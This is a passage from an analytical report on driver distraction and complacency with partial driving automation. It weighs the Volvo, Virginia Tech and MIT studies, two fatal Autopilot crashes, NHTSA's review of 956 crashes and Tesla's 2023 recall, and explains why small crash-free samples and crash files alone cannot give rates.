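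Several things could have made group C different. The researchers recruited people who drove more on highways, gave them training that emphasised the benefits of the automation, and lent them cars with newer software. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the published version of the follow-up, that long exposure to roads where the system works well may lead to distraction almost immediately. They had not expected this result.

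The Volvo trial is therefore better evidence that drivers do more secondary tasks when they use partial automation than that these tasks increase from week to week. Even the first conclusion needs qualifying, as the Utah results do, because drivers may have saved both Pilot Assist and their secondary tasks for easy stretches of road.

### Owners and newcomers in Virginia

A month may be too short for complacency to develop fully. In *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, Virginia Tech researchers Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) compared newcomers with people who already owned a car with these systems. The newcomers were the 120 people who had borrowed a car for four weeks in NHTSA's study of Level 2 systems. The 30 owners, 12 of them in Teslas, were recorded driving their own cars for about a year.

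For the owners, the researchers drew 200 pairs of ten-second clips. Both clips in a pair showed the same driver at a similar speed and time of day, one with steering and speed assistance both on and the other with both available but off. For the borrowers, they took 15-second clips from every suitable period but did not match them. The eyes-off-road figures below are the average share of each clip that drivers spent looking away from the road, including glances at the mirrors and instruments.

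| | Owners | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a secondary task, automation on | 58% | 60% |
| Clips with a secondary task, automation off | 47% | 69% |
| Time with eyes off the road ahead, automation on | 20% | 17% |
| Time with eyes off the road ahead, automation off | 13% | 18% |

Owners' odds of doing a secondary task were 1.54 times as high with the automation on (95 percent interval 1.03 to 2.30). For tasks that needed the eyes, the hands or both, the odds were 1.81 times as high. Borrowers, by contrast, did more secondary tasks when driving manually.

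Dunn and colleagues explained the contrast with three phases of adaptation. In the novelty phase, drivers test the system and don't fully trust it. In the second phase, they know roughly what it can do and may begin to rely on it too much. In the third, they are experienced users, and the low workload may make them inattentive or drowsy. The researchers placed the borrowers in the novelty phase throughout and the owners mostly beyond it. When they excluded five people who had owned their cars for less than three months, the odds of a visual or manual task roughly doubled with the automation on. This increase was slightly larger than in the full sample, which weakly supports experience as the cause.

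The table suggests another explanation. With the automation on, the two groups did secondary tasks about equally often. The gap was much larger in manual driving, where the owners did them less often. If owners had learned to drive manually on the harder stretches, as the Utah commuters seemed to do, the same pattern would appear even if they hadn't grown more complacent. Matching by speed and time of day doesn't remove this effect, because a driver can meet heavy traffic and an open road at the same speed on the same afternoon.

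The groups differed in more than experience. The borrowers received about an hour and a half of training, drove unfamiliar cars and had to cover at least 60 miles each weekday. The owners had chosen their cars, and some had systems that only steered them back when they drifted out of the lane. Nobody followed the same driver through all three phases.

Drowsiness doesn't fit the proposed phases well. Dunn and colleagues expected it among experienced users, but found signs of it in only 0.6 percent of the owners' trips, compared with 5.4 percent of the borrowers' clips with both systems on. The novelty phase also doesn't seem to have a fixed length. Dunn and colleagues assumed it would last at least several weeks, but the Model 3 drivers changed noticeably after the first week, and the third Volvo group was distracted from the start.

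The results for the 12 Tesla owners were also mixed. They did secondary tasks about as often with the automation on as off. But with it on, 9.3 percent of their glances at things unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds, compared with 6.7 percent in the whole sample of owners. Counting tasks would not reveal this difference. The subset is too small to show how common such long glances are among Tesla owners.

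Other evidence makes it plausible that drivers become complacent with experience, and many Autopilot users admitted to this in interviews. *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use* (Carsten, Perrier and Jamson, 2023), a review for the British transport department, concluded that partial automation makes drivers less attentive than they are when driving manually. That conclusion is about the effect of using the system, and there is much less evidence that the effect keeps growing with use.

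### Watching less, or failing when needed?

Dunn and colleagues called the 2019 MIT result surprising because they expected drivers who had adapted to the automation to be less vigilant. But the glance data did not rule out that drivers can watch less and still respond in time, and an alarm may help them do so.

The Tesla owners in Virginia took an average of 0.51 seconds to react in a sample of 61 warnings to take over immediately. They took an average of 2.23 seconds when the car only reminded them to put their hands on the wheel. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that a slow response to a routine reminder is a poor predictor of how fast someone will react to an emergency. The 2.8 seconds that Model 3 drivers took to return a hand to the wheel therefore seems less alarming.

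The average, however, leaves out every warning that drew no visible response, so it can't show how often drivers failed to respond. It also doesn't show whether the drivers who reacted did so well. In nearly 9 percent of the takeover warnings with usable video, the driver's eyes had been closed long enough for the driver to count as drowsy. That is only six cases, but it is a much higher share than in the owners' ordinary driving.

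In the same recordings, crashes and near-crashes did not rise and fall with distraction. *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019), a summary of the study by the research charity that sponsored it, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reports that owners were more distracted with the automation on but did not have a significantly higher rate of crashes and near-crashes. Borrowers did fewer secondary tasks with the automation on but had a higher rate, perhaps because they were testing its limits. Secondary tasks had no significant effect on the rate in either group, but with only 54 events among the borrowers and 147 among the owners, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

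Experiments can show failures more directly. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and others in which the researchers told drivers to stay vigilant while using partial automation. The drivers took up visual-manual tasks anyway, then failed to recover when the automation broke down unexpectedly. This shows that distraction can keep a driver from responding when needed, but not how often that happens to owners on familiar roads, who can put their phones away when traffic builds up.

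The MIT study has one advantage over the month-long trials on this question, because many of its owners took part long enough for the novelty to wear off. If their responses had deteriorated badly over the year, late responses should have started to appear in the annotated epochs, at least for hazards that Autopilot could not handle. The annotators found none, though they could have missed a slower decline.

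IIHS acknowledged in 2024 that the safety effect of the Model 3 drivers' new habits is hard to measure. Short lapses should be safer than long ones, but if they become frequent enough, the attention between them may be of little use. Mueller and colleagues did not measure the consequences of the lapses, and their month of data can't show whether the habits had settled by the end.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety announced a larger study in *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025). Virginia Tech would analyse recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. The researchers plan to examine what part distraction and drowsiness play in crashes and near-crashes, and whether drivers switch the automation on because they already intend to do something else.

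## What do crashes show that a crash-free sample could not?

The MIT dataset contained no crashes in 112,427 miles on Autopilot. Most people would drive that far without a crash whether or not they were paying close attention, so only other records can show what happens when supervision fails.

### How many crashes should the sample have contained?

US police report about six million crashes a year, and Americans drive a little over three trillion miles, or roughly 500,000 miles per reported crash. At that rate, the MIT owners' Autopilot miles would produce 0.22 crashes on average. If crashes are independent, the probability of seeing none is e^(−0.22), or about 80 percent.

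| Crash rate | Expected crashes in the sample | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000,000 miles (half the average) | 0.11 | 89% |
| One per 500,000 miles (the average) | 0.22 | 80% |
| One per 250,000 miles (double) | 0.45 | 64% |
| One per 50,000 miles (ten times) | 2.2 | 11% |

Even if Autopilot had doubled the owners' risk, they would probably have had no crashes. If the average crash rate and double that rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the lack of crashes raises the probability of the average rate only from 50 to 56 percent. By the rule of three, the sample excludes rates above about one crash per 37,500 miles, 13 times the average. To rule out a doubling, the owners would have needed about 750,000 crash-free miles, nearly seven times as many as they drove.

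The average of one crash per 500,000 miles is only a rough guide for these owners. They used Autopilot mostly at highway speeds, and crashes are rarer per mile on motorways than on other roads. But many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so any one car is in a crash more often than that. Neither adjustment would make the absence of crashes informative. Fatal crashes happen less than once per 80 million miles, so it would take more than 700 studies of this size to expect one.

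Tesla reported one accident per 2.91 million Autopilot miles for late 2018, against a national average of one per 500,000, but most of this apparent advantage disappears when similar crashes are compared. Tesla typically counts only crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Airbags deploy in 18 percent of police-reported crashes, so the national average works out to about one airbag crash per 2.8 million miles, almost the same as Tesla's figure. The comparison is crude, since it mixes all kinds of roads and cars.

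### Two drivers who did not react

Two American drivers died while using Autopilot in the years when the MIT team was recording Tesla owners. In May 2016 a lorry turned left across Joshua Brown's path on a Florida highway, and his Model S drove under its trailer. According to Consumer Reports, he had set the car to 74 mph on a road with a 65 mph limit and many intersections. In March 2018 a Model X steered Walter Huang out of his lane in Mountain View, California, and into the end of a concrete barrier. The car sped up to 71 mph, gave no collision warning and did not brake, according to KTVU's *NTSB*, a local television report on the investigators' findings.

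| | Brown | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Time on Autopilot during the trip | 37 minutes | About 19 minutes without a break before the crash |
| Hands detected on the wheel | 25 seconds in total | 34 of the last 60 seconds, but none of the last six |
| Alerts to hold the wheel | Seven visual, six audible | Two visual, one audible, all over 15 minutes before the crash |
| Phone use | None established | Probably a game |
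| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None | None |

EHS Today (2017) reported that Brown had made no attempt to control the car for at least two minutes. He had seven seconds to see the lorry according to NHTSA's first review, and about ten according to a later reconstruction. The NTSB named the lorry driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention as the probable causes, and attributed his inattention to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop supervising for long periods.

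It is uncertain what Brown was doing instead. His family's lawyer told Fortune (2017) that the findings should put to rest reports that he had been watching a film. The 25-second figure is also inexact, because the torque sensor can miss hands resting lightly on the wheel. But he had plenty of time to react and did nothing, which is hard to explain if he was watching the road.

In Huang's case, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot steered the car off course because of the system's limitations, and that he didn't respond because of overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, "likely from a cell phone game application". His phone's logs showed that the game was active during the trip, but not whether he was holding the phone. KTVU left "likely" out of its headline and reported that he was playing.

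Brown had his hands off the wheel for almost the whole trip, but Huang had his on it for more than half of the last minute, so a rule requiring hands on the wheel would have done little to identify Huang as inattentive. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways to monitor drivers and keep the automation within its intended limits. By its 2020 hearing on Huang's death, only Tesla had not responded, according to the Boston television station WHDH.

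Huang's death also counts against the MIT team's idea that owners stay safe by learning where Autopilot fails. He had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, but knowing this did not protect him when he was distracted. If the MIT cameras had filmed him taking over on those trips, the annotators would have recorded a series of timely responses.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

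NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which began with collisions with parked emergency vehicles, found the same failure many times, which suggests that the two crashes were not freak events. Fortune (2022), covering an earlier stage of the investigation, reported that drivers in many of the crashes had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, yet did nothing to avoid the collision. In the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see the emergency vehicles for an average of eight seconds. Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average, too late to warn the driver.

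NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. According to its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), it set aside 489 of them for reasons such as the other vehicle being at fault, Autopilot being off, too little data, or the crash being unrelated to the question. Of those 489, 75 involved FSD Beta. The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups.

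| Type of crash | Crashes | The driver's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | Did not act, or acted too late, despite having time |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | Used Autopilot in conditions Tesla advised against |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 | Apparently did not realise that the car had stopped steering |

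The frontal crashes, 13 of which were fatal and killed 14 people, are the best evidence about detection. In 109 of them, NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car at 70 mph covers about 155 metres in that time. NHTSA also examined vehicle data from 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all, and in 78 percent the driver steered that late or not at all. The two groups must overlap, so in at least 60 percent of the incidents the driver neither braked nor steered before the last second.

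Some of these drivers may have been watching the road, seen the obstacle and waited too long for Autopilot to slow down as it usually did. That failure of judgement would still count against functional vigilance.

The 145 low-grip crashes concern self-regulation, meaning drivers' judgement about when to use Autopilot. Once the tyres lost grip, the car generally left its lane almost at once, so even an alert driver might not have saved it. The avoidable mistake was using Autopilot on slippery roads. Seven of the 13 MIT-AVT owners surveyed in 2016 said they often used it in rain or snow, so people like the volunteers took this risk too.

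The accidental switch-offs happened when a driver turned the wheel firmly enough to cancel Autosteer but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed and drifted out of the lane. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused automatic steering when the driver steered, then resumed it automatically. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a system that did so much of the driving with weak checks on the driver.

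The pattern held across all of Tesla's hardware versions and persisted for years. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural Virginia highway hit the side of a lorry turning across its path, in a fatal crash much like Brown's seven years earlier. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen that lorry in time too.

### The recall and the unfinished follow-up

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, effectively every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot, and issued a software update to fix them. About 99 percent had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

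NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts of the remedy. Tesla made the alerts larger and moved them higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y. It monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and as they approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. A new setting let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With that setting on, turning the wheel cancelled cruise control as well as automatic steering, so that drivers would realize from the sudden slowdown that they had to drive.

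On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy was enough. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites as part of the reason 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal crashes, six involved a loss of traction, and five happened after the driver accidentally switched Autopilot off. The single-pull setting, meant to prevent the last kind, was off by default in recalled cars, and NHTSA's testers found that drivers could change it while driving. With the cabin camera covered, the testers could not detect that the update had changed when warnings began.

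Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is a much slower pace than the 216 crashes of the same three types that NHTSA counted in the year to August 2023. But the count was preliminary and the cars had received the update at different times, so these figures don't show that the recall caused the drop. A proper comparison needs the miles driven on Autopilot each week with and without the remedy, and the numbers of warnings and suspensions. NHTSA asked Tesla for these data. Tesla's answers were due in July 2024, but in August the agency extended the deadline for some of them, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024).

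NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion since. In a September 2026 letter, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether the agency had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera blocked or the driver wearing sunglasses, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). He cited 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that seem to show people asleep in moving Teslas. NHTSA also has two open investigations into Full Self-Driving, but they mainly concern how that system drives.

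### Why crash files can't give a rate

NHTSA's file contains only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who noticed a parked fire engine and braked in time. The finding that 82 percent of drivers braked late or not at all therefore applies only to drivers who crashed, and we should expect a high figure in that group. It is little evidence of how other drivers behave.

| Hazards met | Late responses | Crashes after a late response | Crashes after a prompt response | Late share of crashes |
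|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100 (1 in 10,000) | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100 (1 in 100) | 80 | 20 | 80% |

Drivers in the second row are a hundred times as likely to respond late, but both rows produce the same file of 100 crashes. To tell them apart, NHTSA would have needed to know how many hazards drivers met, including those they handled well, and it had no such count. The MIT study, by contrast, counted thousands of successes but could easily leave out a lapse that Autopilot made harmless.

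The count of crashes is incomplete as well. Tesla receives data mainly from crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and only if the car has a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's own data had missed. Even when a crash is reported, outsiders may learn nothing about the driver. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a woman who died in Missouri in April 2025 when her Model Y hit a guardrail. Tesla told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged but blacked out the account of what happened, so outsiders can't tell whether she was inattentive or ill, or whether the car failed.

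The crashes disprove the claim that drivers using Autopilot never miss a hazard they had time to see. They don't contradict the MIT counts, because failures that kill people across a whole fleet can still be too rare to appear in 21 cars. Tesla owners had driven over a billion miles on Autopilot by early 2019, and almost certainly drove well over another billion by August 2023. Dividing NHTSA's 211 frontal crashes by just one billion miles gives one crash per 4.7 million miles, or 0.02 expected crashes in the MIT sample. Even if NHTSA missed nine out of ten such crashes, the sample would have had a 79 percent chance of containing none.

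Late responses that end harmlessly must be more common than crashes, but they could still be rare enough for the MIT sample to contain none. If owners across the fleet met a tricky situation every 9.2 miles, as the MIT owners did, they would meet about 109 million in a billion miles, with one known frontal crash per 515,000 situations. Even on the most generous assumptions, the MIT count of zero can rule out only a late-response rate above about one in 2,900. Drivers could therefore have responded late 40 times as often as they had these crashes, and the annotators would still have had about an even chance of finding no late responses.
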